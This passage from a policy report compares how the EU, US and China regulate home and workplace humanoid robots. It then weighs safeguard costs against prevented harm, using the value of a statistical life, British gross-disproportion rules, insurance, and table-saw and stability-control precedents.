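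The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, these requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, among others. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have at least two months to block the Commission's text.

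European trade unions consider the change dangerous. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record of why. They argue that safeguards for such systems are unsettled until August 2028, and that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exempt AI-supported braking entirely.

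The legal gap before 2028 is mainly a lack of detailed rules, such as those on the quality of training data. The Machinery Regulation already requires a record of safety decisions where the system counts as self-evolving, and its essential safety requirements apply in full in the meantime, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The detailed rules will arrive in 2028, on the same day as the high-risk rules for other products with built-in AI.

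European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk AI. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Until the Commission adopts its own text, manufacturers of machines may rely on the AI Act's standards, but most of those don't exist yet.

The amendment may also help with staged rollouts. The text on EUR-Lex lets member states permit real-world tests of such AI systems if they first draw up detailed rules and notify the Commission. A country could use this to supervise a trial in a few hundred homes.

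### Security and liability in Europe

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, including robots. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. From December 2027, they must also sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

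The EU Cyber Resilience Act would have only partly changed the Unitree case. The duty to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours probably wouldn't have applied, because the researchers reported no attacks, but the duty to fix flaws without delay would have. Robots sold before December 2027, including many of the first humanoids, stay outside most of the act unless someone substantially modifies them later.

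The new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, once member states have written it into national law. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software now counts as a product. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that its updates introduce, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. Anyone who is injured can claim, including a visitor or a child who never agreed to have the robot around.

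Under the European rules, courts can also order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. In Xiangyang, the girl's family said nobody would show them the robot's logs. In Europe, a company that withheld logs could lose its case. Courts also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, such as one in the Machinery Regulation.

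### United States: mostly after the harm

American workplace safety law applies to employers. If a humanoid robot injures a warehouse worker, OSHA can cite the company that deployed it for violating the general duty to control recognised hazards, or for violating older rules on machine guards and lockout. The manufacturer needs no permit to sell the robot.

The US version of ISO 10218, ANSI/A3 R15.06, was published in October 2025, according to Robot Today's *Humanoid Robotics Standards HEIS 2026 vs. the International Landscape*. A technical report, TR R15.108, helps companies analyse the hazards of legged and other balancing robots. This guidance is voluntary, but an employer who has never read it will find it harder to claim that a fall was unforeseeable.

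Outside inspection often comes from buyers and covers a single site, as it did for Digit. This suits an industrial standard that treats safety as a property of the whole application, including the task, the floor and the people. It doesn't suit a home, where nobody has the job of assessing the application and a family can't reasonably repeat the risk assessment when a grandchild comes to stay.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is responsible for household products. It doesn't approve products before they are sold, but it can order a recall of one that presents a substantial hazard, and it can write mandatory standards. However, it must by law rely on a voluntary standard if that would adequately reduce the risk and most of the industry is likely to comply. To set a mandatory standard for home humanoids, the agency would have to show that voluntary standards aren't enough, and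 the evidence for that would consist largely of injuries.

Lawsuits also press manufacturers to make robots safe. An injured person can sue under state law, and a large award can lead a manufacturer to change a design faster than any agency could. A manufacturer with plenty of assets therefore has good reason to build a safe robot, and more reason than a start-up that would go bankrupt after its first serious accident.

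The robot bills in Congress deal mainly with competition from China. The American Security Robotics Act would restrict federal purchases of ground robots, including humanoids, from countries such as China. The National Commission on Robotics Act would create a commission to advise on the industry. Neither bill would require home robots to detect toddlers.

### China: many standards, few of them mandatory yet

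On 28 February 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) presented a six-part standards system for humanoids, covering areas from terminology and computing to safety and applications. It includes five grades of robot intelligence. The system was largely a plan for standards still to be written. In August the ministry was proposing to write at least 100 standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Robot Today therefore overstates the system's progress when it describes China as the only place with a complete national standard for humanoids.

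Regulators approved China's first six national standards for humanoid robots in October, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). The standards take effect on 1 April 2027. The one Gasgoo names has a GB/T number, so it is recommended, not mandatory.

Most of the figures in these standards measure ability. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview with one of the drafters, lists a success rate of at least 90% for picking up rigid objects with one arm and 85% for fragile ones. The clearest safety figure is a recommended top speed of 0.5 m/s when a robot approaches people. For a robot with an effective mass of 20 kg, this speed is about the limit for hitting the chest of someone who is free to move, but four times the limit for hitting the face. The newspaper describes it as a walking speed. If it covers only walking,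 it would not limit how fast a robot could kick while standing still.

Another standard, published in June, gives each humanoid a 29-character identity code. Xinhua reports that manufacturers must register every humanoid sold or used in China, and that anyone who replaces a key part must get authorisation and retest the robot. The platform had already assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots. It is unclear whether a seller who ignores the standard breaks any law, but a register like this would solve one of the harder problems of a recall, which is finding robots that have been resold.

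The nine mandatory standards that the ministry proposed in December are further off. MIIT's official notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), gives the public one week, until 9 December, to comment on whether drafting should go ahead. AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026) reports an 18-month drafting cycle for each standard, so the texts would be finished in mid-2028 at the earliest.

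Besides ethics and data recording, the nine standards cover electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data and management of the whole machine, according to Stan. None of their titles refers to detecting people or to falling, though the mechanical safety standard could cover both. UBTECH, Unitree and AGIBOT are helping to draft the ethics standard. They bring knowledge of the machines to the committee, but they also have the most to lose from strict rules.

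The planned ethics standard has attracted the most attention, but it would do little to prevent collisions. Xinhua lists its provisions as automatic protection of private settings, a constant reminder that the machine is a robot, confirmation before intimate contact, and a single control that switches off the robot's emotional mode but is not an emergency stop. The science ministry comes closer to an emergency stop by asking developers to let people suspend or terminate a robot's operation, as Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports, but its guidelines apply to research and development.

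### One home humanoid in three markets

Suppose a company starts selling the same humanoid in all three places in mid-2027. The robot weighs 30 kg, walks on two legs, detects people with a trained model, follows spoken requests and receives monthly updates. The table is an assessment of what each market would then require. The European column assumes that the Machinery Regulation applies and that the person detector counts as self-evolving.

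| Safeguard | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on force | Required in general terms | No specific rule | 0.5 m/s near people, recommended |
| Detecting people | Required | No specific rule | Standard on perception, recommended |
| Safe behaviour when power fails | Required | No specific rule | Possibly in a planned standard |
| Limits on movement | Must stay within its defined task and space | No specific rule | Standard on motion control, recommended |
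| Plan check | Not required by name | No specific rule | Not required by name |
| Protection against hacking | Required for safety software, wider rules from December 2027 | No general federal rule | Mandatory standard on cryptography planned |
| Event recorder | Safety decisions, kept for a year | No specific rule | Mandatory standard planned |
| Outside check before sale | Yes, for the person detector | No | No check specific to humanoids |

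A company launching a robot in Europe would have to begin the assessment with a notified body many months before the launch, and a major update to the person detector could require a new assessment. In the United States, the company could ship as soon as the robot was ready and would not deal with an authority until something went wrong. In China, it would register each robot, and it would be prudent to build to the recommended standards because parts of them may well become mandatory.

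The three markets also differ in what happens after an accident. If a robot broke a child's arm, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation would require the manufacturer to notify the authorities without undue delay, even if it believed the robot had no defect. In the United States, the manufacturer would have to report the accident only if there were signs of a defect or an unreasonable risk. An American family might recover more money in court, but they would first need to find a lawyer and an expert who could explain the robot's software to a jury.

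No market has a law that explicitly requires a plan check. European law comes closest because it requires a manufacturer's risk assessment to cover foreseeable misuse, and people can be expected to ask a home robot to fetch medicine. But no standard describes how to test whether a robot will bring the wrong medicine, so a manufacturer can meet the requirement with a one-sentence warning in the manual.

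The company will probably build one body for all three markets, since a second production line costs more than a few extra sensors. American and Chinese buyers would then get the hardware that European law requires. But they might not get the same protection, because speed limits and stopping distances are software settings that the company can vary by country.

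## Weighing the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents

A company that sells the same humanoid in Europe, the United States and China still has to decide how far to go beyond each market's legal minimum. One way to decide is a cost-benefit test. A safeguard pays for itself if the harm it is likely to prevent is worth more than the safeguard costs:

(r₀ − r₁) × H > c

Here r₀ is the number of accidents per robot-year (one robot in use for one year) without the safeguard, r₁ is the number with it, H is the average harm of an accident, measured in money, and c is the cost of the safeguard per robot-year. A company can estimate c fairly well and look up values for H, but r₀ is hard to estimate because few companies run robots without the safeguard to measure it.

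### Parts, certification and lost speed

The distributor Walker Industrial's product page *SE2L-H05LP* lists a safety laser scanner with a five-metre protection zone at $3,527. Cheaper models started at $1,992, according to Motion and Mechatronics' *Datalogic Safety Laser Scanners From AutomationDirect* (2021). One scanner covers about 270 degrees, so a vehicle that needs protection on every side may carry several. Four of the more expensive model would cost about $14,100, though a manufacturer buying thousands should pay less.

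The calculations below use an illustrative safeguard that costs $2,000 and lasts five years, or $400 per robot-year. The $2,000 is a tenth of the purchase price of 1X's home humanoid NEO, which costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*).

Certification prices are harder to find, because testing companies usually quote for each project. Manufacturers pay much of the cost once per design, so the cost per robot falls as sales grow. If certifying a safeguard cost $1 million, for example, it would add $1,000 to each robot for a company that sold 1,000 robots and $1 for a company that sold a million. Small manufacturers can reduce this cost, but not eliminate it, by buying a safety controller that the supplier has already certified.

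Having to reassess safety after every change can also discourage improvements. Bajrami and colleagues raised output in two factory cells by 9%, but they could not persuade any other company to try their method. Even the two companies that took part were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed its tests, because any change required a new risk assessment. They cite a survey of German firms that install robots, in which 75% said safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use data to reassess a cell already in operation.

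A safeguard that slows a robot can cost more in lost production than in parts. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that soldered cables in a motor factory without a fence. The researchers, who work for the robot maker Neuromeka, recorded the robot and the people around it while it made ten motors. They then replayed the recordings under different safety rules and compared the production times with those of a robot that never slowed for people.

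A simple rule that stopped the robot whenever anything came within 0.2 metres of its table would have added 23% to production time. The researchers' own monitor, which uses a neural network to locate obstacles in 3D laser scans and slows the robot before stopping it, added 9%. A third method, with stop zones that grow and shrink with the speed of each part of the arm, added 11%.

Suppose a robot works 2,000 hours a year and each hour of full-speed work is worth $10. The simple rule would cost about $3,740 a year in lost output and the neural network about $1,650, both far more than the $400 for parts.

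False stops and low speed also trade off against each other. Bajrami and colleagues express the time lost to a protection zone as:

lost time = c_s λ + c_p (1 − v / v_max)

Here λ is the number of stops per hour, c_s is the time lost per stop, v is the speed the zone permits, v_max is full speed, and c_p is the time lost in an hour if the robot doesn't move at all, which is 3,600 seconds. Suppose the robot loses 20 seconds per stop. With a large zone that permits full speed but causes 12 stops an hour, it loses 240 seconds an hour. With a small zone that causes two stops but limits it to 90% of full speed, it loses 400. In a busier aisle, where the large zone causes 30 stops and the small one causes five, the losses are 600 and 460 seconds, so the small zone is better.

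Lost speed matters much less in a home than in a factory, where every extra second costs money. Few families mind if the laundry takes 20% longer to fold, so moving slowly near people is one of the least burdensome safeguards a home robot can have.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the dollar amount a government assigns to preventing one expected death, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average, without knowing whose. Economists estimate what people will pay from surveys and from people's choices, such as how much extra pay they require to do a more dangerous job.

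The US Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021). The department adjusts the figure for inflation and growth in real incomes. It was $13.7 million for 2024 and $9.1 million for 2012.

The table shows how much harm the $400 safeguard would have to prevent to break even. The first row uses the value of a statistical life, and the others use average payments from the Ohio compensation records that Suresh and colleagues analysed. Each row assumes that the safeguard prevents only the kind of harm listed in that row.

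| Harm prevented | Value per case | Robot-years per case at break-even | Cases a year among a million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | $14,200,000 | 35,500 | 28 |
| Injury that ends a working life | $677,737 | 1,700 | 590 |
| Injury with eight or more days off work | $47,526 | 119 | 8,400 |
| Average compensation claim | $7,718 | 19 | 52,000 |
| Claim for medical care only | $816 | 2 | 490,000 |

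A safeguard that prevents several kinds of harm needs to prevent fewer cases of each to cover its cost. For example, preventing 14 deaths and 26,000 average-sized claims a year would also be enough.

Twenty-eight deaths a year is a lot compared with the 41 robot-related deaths that Layne found at American workplaces over 26 years. But those workplaces had far fewer than a million robots, many of them behind fences. A low accident rate among fenced robots isn't evidence that the fences were a waste of money.

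For a robot that works 2,000 hours a year, one claim every 19 years is 26 claims per million hours. Nobody has measured the accident rate of unprotected humanoids well enough to say whether a safeguard could prevent that many. Agility's 65,000 hours with Digit are too few to rule out such a rate. A safeguard on a home robot that works two hours a day would have to prevent 71 claims per million hours to recover its cost, because the robot works fewer hours a year.

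The same method can show what a faster but less reliable safeguard might cost. In the motor factory example, the neural network saves about $2,090 a year compared with the simple stopping rule. One additional death per 6,800 robot-years, caused by the network failing to detect someone, would cancel those savings. Kim and colleagues did not seek full safety certification for the network, so nobody knows whether it would cause fewer deaths than that.

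### What compensation payments leave out

The Ohio figures cover medical care, part of the worker's lost wages and money set aside for future payments. They leave out pain, lost enjoyment of life and unpaid care by relatives. Suresh and colleagues also did not adjust them for inflation, so an injury from 2001 appears cheaper than the same injury would be today.

The difference is greatest for deaths. The one death in the Ohio records cost $154,863, about 1% of the $14.2 million value of a statistical life. Using the full value would raise the average claim from $7,718 to about $20,800, and the $400 safeguard would then need to prevent only one claim every 52 robot-years.

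The Ohio average overstates what a safeguard would save per claim, because it includes expensive falls and back injuries that no sensor on a robot would have prevented. Claims for contact with objects and equipment, the kind most relevant to robot safeguards, average $5,503. At that figure, the safeguard has to prevent one claim every 14 robot-years to cover its cost.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, tries to include the injured person's own loss when it values an injury. Its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* estimates that an injury that keeps someone off work for at least a week costs society £45,600, of which £28,300 is lost quality of life. A decision based only on medical bills and wages would leave out more than half of that cost.

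### Gross disproportion

An ordinary cost-benefit test rejects a safeguard that costs even slightly more than the harm it prevents. British workplace law puts the burden on the employer to justify leaving a safeguard out. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal ruled that an employer may omit a practicable safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains the resulting standard, which requires employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable".

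No formula determines when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but HSE describes rules of thumb from its nuclear inspectors. The cost may be up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice the benefit for low risks to the public, and ten times for high ones. Using the factor of ten and the American value of a life, an employer would have to install the $400 safeguard if it prevented three deaths a year among a million robots.

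Britain's HSE, however, puts the cost of a work death at £2.26 million, less than a third of the American figure even at two dollars to the pound. The disproportion factor then offsets much or all of the difference, so the two countries may require similar spending on the same robot.

The rule doesn't make employers install every conceivable safeguard. HSE warns its inspectors against this "belt and braces" approach and says they may require another barrier only if its cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. It also says that companies cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to excuse poor engineering or avoid established good practice. Little good practice has been established for humanoids, so companies would have to rely more on cost-benefit calculations, for which they have poor data.

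HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* lets a company count the costs of installation, training, maintenance and slower production, but the company must subtract any savings, such as less damage to its equipment. For a humanoid, the savings could be substantial, because a safeguard that prevents a fall onto a person may also prevent an expensive repair. HSE also lets companies discount future safety benefits by up to 1.5% a year, because people value a benefit today more than the same one later. Discounting at the full 1.5% would raise the break-even point for the $2,000 safeguard only from $400 to $418 a year.

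### Diminishing returns

Each additional safety layer has less harm left to prevent. Suppose an unprotected robot causes $1,000 of expected harm a year and each layer removes 90% of what remains. The last column shows the most that a British employer might have to spend if the highest disproportion factor applied.

| Layer | Harm remaining before it | Harm it removes | Ten times the harm it removes |
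|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1,000 | $900 | $9,000 |
| Second | $100 | $90 | $900 |
| Third | $10 | $9 | $90 |

If each layer costs $400 a year, only the first passes the ordinary test. The second passes with a factor of ten but not with a factor of three, and the third fails with either factor. The table's figures apply only if the layers fail independently. If they share causes of failure, the later layers are worth even less.

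Returns diminish separately for each hazard. Suppose $900 of the $1,000 comes from collisions and $100 from wrong medicines. A first layer against collisions would remove $810 of harm, and a second would remove only $81. A barcode check that caught 90% of the wrong medicines would remove $90, slightly more than the second collision layer, and would probably be cheaper. A company should therefore look for unprotected hazards before adding another layer against one it already covers.

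These sums also leave out events that affect the whole fleet. Suppose a fleet of a million robots has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a faulty update or an attack that causes $10 billion of harm, the equivalent of about 700 deaths. The expected harm is $10 million a year, or $10 per robot. If the third layer would prevent all of this harm, its value rises from $9 to $19.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected harm per robot-year | Total value of the third layer |
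|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 | $10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 | $19 |
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $109 |
| 1 in 20 | $500 | $509 |

A layer that costs $15 a year fails the test in the first row and passes in the second. The $400 layer passes only if the disaster is expected at least once every 26 years or so. Nobody can choose between these rows from experience, because by the rule used earlier for test hours, it would take about 3,000 years without a disaster to show that the yearly chance is below one in a thousand.

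The guess about how likely the disaster is matters less for safeguards whose cost hardly depends on the number of robots. Ten dollars per robot per year is $10 million a year for a fleet of one million, enough to pay 30 security engineers more than $300,000 each. Staged updates and a separate key for the remote stop should cost much less than that. For a fleet this large, they would be worth having even if the disaster were several times less likely.

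### Who pays and who gets hurt

The people who pay for a safeguard are often not the people it protects. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) breaks down the average cost of British work accidents by how much the injured person, the employer and the government each bear.

| Accident | Injured person | Employer | Government | Employer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | £2,012,000 | £111,200 | £140,900 | 5% |
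| Injury with at least seven days off work | £28,000 | £7,800 | £9,800 | 17% |
| Injury with up to six days off work | £580 | £150 | £560 | 12% |

An employer that considered only its own costs would install a safeguard against fatal accidents only if it prevented about 20 times as many deaths as needed to justify its cost to society. Legal duties, fines and concern for staff push employers to spend more, but their financial incentive to prevent accidents is weak, especially for the worst ones.

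The manufacturer may have even less reason to spend. It pays for the safeguard when it builds the robot, while the buyer, the buyer's visitors and public health services bear much of the cost of an accident. It can recover its spending through a higher price only if buyers value the safeguard, and a family comparing two robots' prices and lifting strength in a shop can't see which one would detect a crawling baby.

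Liability law corrects some of this, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose the manufacturer in the fleet example has assets of $100 million. A $10 billion disaster would bankrupt it and leave 99% of the harm for others to bear. If the chance of such a disaster is one in a thousand each year, the company's expected loss is 10 cents per robot a year, compared with $10 for society. A manufacturer that cared only about its own money would therefore spend far too little on prevention.

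### Whether insurance can help

Insurers could bring these incentives closer together by charging more to cover dangerous robots. In November 2025, a business incubator in China's Hubei province insured two humanoids for a year at about 5,000 yuan ($707) each, according to the Hangzhou government's *Insurance policy for humanoid robots* (2025). The policy covers damage to the robot and injuries to other people, and it pays up to 500,000 yuan (about $71,000). The maximum payout might cover a broken wrist, but the American value of a statistical life is 200 times as much.

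The premium gives a rough indication of how much harm the insurer expects. An insurer that hopes to profit must expect to pay out less than $707 per robot each year, and some of that is for repairs, which can cost 30,000 to 300,000 yuan each. But Wang Guojun, a professor of insurance in Beijing, says insurers lack data on how often accidents happen and how much they cost. The premium is therefore weak evidence of the actual risk.

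Savings on a premium this low would also not pay for much safety equipment. If the $400 safeguard halved the premium, the owner would save about $354 a year. Insurance may even increase the number of accidents, because owners who no longer fear an expensive repair will use their robots more. The incubator's chairman expects this increase in use and considers it an advantage, since many companies hesitate to use such expensive machines.

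By April 2026, US state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. The report is mainly about generative AI in business. Whether such an exclusion applies to a robot run by a foundation model will depend on the policy's wording, so an owner should check before assuming that ordinary liability insurance covers an injury.

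CSIS attributes the retreat largely to missing information. Insurers can't tell which models their customers use or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist, so they can't offer careful companies a lower price. Insurance also works by spreading occasional losses over many customers who have accidents at different times, but one faulty model shared by many customers could cause thousands of losses at once.

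The think tank proposes a national database of AI incidents, licensed organisations that verify companies' safeguards, and federal support for catastrophic losses that private insurers can't absorb. The first two would help with robots by providing the missing accident data and showing which safeguards work. Insurers have played this role before, when fire insurance underwriters founded the main American body for fire codes in 1896. Federal support is riskier because it would relieve companies of the losses they have most reason to fear. The government could reduce this problem by covering only companies whose safeguards have passed an independent check.

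### Safety that brings in revenue

A safeguard can also bring in revenue by letting a robot work in places that would otherwise be closed to it. Agility Robotics describes its safety milestones this way, and expects each stage on its route from factories to homes to be a much larger market than the one before.

Early orders partly support this argument. Koetsier reports that customers have placed more than $300 million in multi-year orders for the barrier-free Digit 5. But the new robot is also stronger than its predecessor, so safety accounts for only part of its appeal, and Agility still has to deliver robots that work as promised.

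If a robot's work is worth $10 an hour, the $400 safeguard pays for itself by letting the robot do 40 more hours of useful work a year, even if it never prevents an injury. For a factory robot, this extra work may be a stronger reason to buy the safeguard than the accidents it prevents.

However, companies mainly earn revenue from safeguards that customers notice. A warehouse manager can see that the fence is gone and more robots fit on the floor, but is unlikely to pay extra for a well-protected signing key, because the protection makes no visible difference until somebody tries to steal the key. Companies therefore have the least commercial reason to invest in some of the safeguards that prevent fleet-wide accidents.

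### Objections to pricing lives

The value of a statistical life measures what people pay for small reductions in risk, and nobody would accept $14.2 million in exchange for certain death. Understood this way, the figure is easier to defend to the many people who object to putting a price on life. Refusing to use a figure also doesn't avoid the choice. A regulator that rejects a $400 safeguard expected to prevent one death per 100,000 robot-years has decided not to spend $40 million to prevent a death, even if nobody does the calculation.

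It is harder to decide whether every life should be assigned the same value. In 2024, the CPSC, which regulates household products in the US, adopted guidance that doubled the value for children to about $26 million in sensitivity analyses. At that value, the $400 safeguard would break even if it prevented 15 children's deaths a year among a million robots, compared with 28 at the Department of Transportation's figure.

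The agency withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it said that the evidence came from only four surveys, none about product accidents, and that the value would halve on a person's 18th birthday. The agency also feared that courts would reject rules based on the higher figure. In 2023, a federal court struck down the agency's rule on window coverings and criticised arithmetic mistakes in its analysis of the rule.

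These are good reasons not to double the value automatically. But even if the value is the same for everyone, some people may need more protection. A toddler is less able to avoid a robot than an adult is, and may live with an injury for 80 years. A careful analysis would account for both in its estimates of accident rates and harm. The notice also says that the agency can give children priority for other reasons, and that Congress has sometimes exempted the agency's rules from cost-benefit analysis.

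Placing a lower value on older people's lives is also unpopular. The Environmental Protection Agency provoked an outcry in 2003 when it applied a "senior discount" to people over 65. Such a discount would be particularly awkward for care robots, because it would justify fewer safeguards for the people most likely to break a hip if a robot pushed them over.

The test also adds up costs and benefits regardless of who receives them. If a robot saves its owner an hour of housework a day and occasionally injures a visiting child, the total may be positive even though the child gains nothing from the owner's free time. The amount people pay to reduce their own risk is a poor guide to how much risk they may impose on someone else. The British factor of up to ten for risks to the public partly addresses this, but it depends on the size of the risk and not on whether anyone consented to it.

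### Averaging over rare disasters

In an expected-harm calculation, a small chance of a disaster counts like a small regular loss. HSE's checklist gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years, with a one in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk is worth only £9,283 in 2003 prices, or about £93,000 with a disproportion factor of ten.

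The sum is small for 20 lives because the plant has only a one-in-4,000 chance of exploding during its lifetime. The weak point of the calculation is the estimate of that probability. If the true chance were one in 1,000 a year, eliminating the risk would be worth about £928,000, even without the disproportion factor. HSE therefore expects companies to test how their results change under different assumptions, and warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more.

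For a fleet of robots run by new software, a factor of three is too optimistic. Engineers have decades of data on chemical plants, but no fleet of a million humanoids has existed. An attacker can also suddenly make a disaster much more likely by finding one new flaw. A company that tests a range of probabilities may find that the answer changes within that range, as it did for the $15 layer.

The company can then try to limit the size of the disaster, which doesn't require knowing its probability. If the $10 billion accident came from a faulty update to all million robots, updating only 10,000 at first would limit the harm to about $100 million, provided the company detected the fault before updating the rest.

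## What earlier safety requirements cost and saved

No government has required safeguards on shop or home robots for long enough to compare the results with the forecasts. The nearest substitutes are table saws and cars, dangerous machines that many families already own. American regulators have estimated the cost of making table saws stop on contact with a finger, and of making cars correct skids and brake automatically. The estimate for skid correction can be checked against later crash records.

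### Table saws that sense skin

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. Saws from the American company SawStop carry a small electrical signal on the blade. Dry wood doesn't affect the signal, but when a finger touches the blade, the signal changes and the saw drives a brake into the blade. The blade stops, and its momentum pulls it below the table. Each stop uses up a $95 brake cartridge and ruins a blade worth $30 to $90.

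CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) would have required similar protection on every new table saw. In the proposed test, a probe representing a finger moves into the spinning blade at 1 m/s, and the saw may cut it no deeper than 3.5 mm. Deeper cuts can reach nerves and arteries. Manufacturers could have used any technology that passed.

The agency estimated that 49,176 people needed medical treatment after touching a table saw blade in 2017, when Americans had about 8.2 million table saws. The injuries cost $3.97 billion in total. Amputations made up 9% of the injuries and 55% of the cost. More than two-thirds of the total cost was pain and suffering, which the agency valued using jury awards.

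Bench saws, the small portable type that makes up most sales, caused $411 of harm per saw per year. An equally dangerous home robot would barely justify the illustrative $400-a-year safeguard, even if it prevented every injury. The saw brake is a much better buy because it costs $338 to $1,210 over the saw's ten-year life.

| Type of saw | Harm over the saw's life | Harm prevented if the brake is 90% effective | Cost of the requirement per saw |
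|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | $3,503 | $3,153 | $338 to $1,210 |
| Contractor (larger, for workshops) | $5,750 | $5,175 | $531 to $1,376 |
| Cabinet (heaviest) | $12,865 | $11,579 | $576 to $1,276 |

CPSC estimated the net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. Those totals assume the brake prevents all the harm, although the agency says in the same document that it assumes 90%. At 90%, the net benefit would be about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion a year. Even at the highest cost estimate, the brake on a bench saw would pay for itself if it prevented 35% of the harm.

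A bigger uncertainty is how well an older safeguard already worked. Since 2010, a voluntary standard has required a newer design of removable blade guard. The agency's study of 2017 injuries found the risk seven times higher on saws without this guard. If the guard is that effective, it was already preventing many of the injuries that the brake was credited with preventing, and the new rule might have had little or no net benefit.

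The yearly figures contradict the study. Most saws came to have the newer guard, so a guard that cut the risk to a seventh should have reduced injuries by more than 40%. But emergency departments treated about 30,000 blade injuries in almost every year from 2010 to 2021. Perhaps careful people were more likely to buy the newer saws, or people used their saws more. Many people also removed the guard to see the blade better or make certain cuts. In accident reports that manufacturers collected, more than half of the injured people whose saws came with the newer guard had taken it off.

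### Patents, prices and the end of the saw rule

The fear that the table saw rule would give SawStop a monopoly was reasonable. SawStop's founders had petitioned for the rule in 2003, and the company stood to gain from it. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Table Saw Standard Would Cost Manufacturers* cites a commissioner who said that SawStop held more than 100 related patents. The rule's text allowed other technologies, but in 2017 a trade tribunal had barred Bosch from importing a competing saw that infringed two SawStop patents. The other alternative on the market was an option on a saw that cost more than $25,000.

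CPSC left royalties out of its cost estimate because they transfer money between companies. That is correct for society as a whole, but saw buyers still pay them. The agency expected the cheapest saws to more than double in price, to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by 17% to 50%. Some people who could no longer afford a new saw would keep an old one or use a more dangerous tool. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024), from the federal office that represents small businesses, predicted that most small saw manufacturers would leave the market.

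In August 2025, the CPSC's chairman announced that the agency would drop the proposed table saw rule along with other proposals. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”* quotes him as objecting to rules that impose unnecessary costs, restrict choice or reduce competition. The Federal Trade Commission also opposed the saw rule because of the patents, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*. The CPSC formally withdrew the proposal that September, 22 years after the petition (CPSC, 2025).

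Robot regulators could copy the form of the table saw test, since a probe can also measure how hard a robot arm presses. They should also check early whether several companies can supply a required safeguard. But they can't yet copy CPSC's calculation of costs and benefits. CPSC knew how often saws injured people, nearly all the harm it wanted to prevent came from the blade, and a saw works the same way for its whole life. The injury rate for home robots isn't known, and they have several unrelated hazards and software that changes with every update.

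### Stability control: checking a forecast

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid, which keeps many cars from leaving the road and rolling over. The United States began phasing in a requirement for it in 2008, and nearly all new cars had to have it by September 2011. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007) forecast that the technology would save 5,319 to 9,611 lives a year once every car had it, compared with a fleet that had none.

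NHTSA attributed 1,547 to 2,534 of the lives saved each year to the requirement, rather than the full total, because carmakers already planned to fit stability control to 71% of 2011 models. The full system cost $479 per car, but the average extra cost was only $58 because many cars would have had some or all of the parts anyway. The forecast net cost was less than $450,000 per life saved, with injuries converted into an equivalent number of lives.

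The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Electronic Stability Control (ESC) saved an estimated 1,144 lives* (2014) shows how researchers later measured the effect. They counted deaths in single-vehicle crashes of cars that had the technology, then worked out how many people would have died without it:

lives saved = F × E / (1 − E)

An earlier comparison put the share of deaths that stability control prevents in passenger cars at 37.8%, counting only the types of crash it affects. In 2012, 734 people died in such crashes in equipped passenger cars. Those deaths were the 62.2% that the technology did not prevent, so it saved 734 × 0.378 / 0.622, or 446 lives. It saved another 698 in light trucks and vans, where it prevents 55.9% of such deaths.

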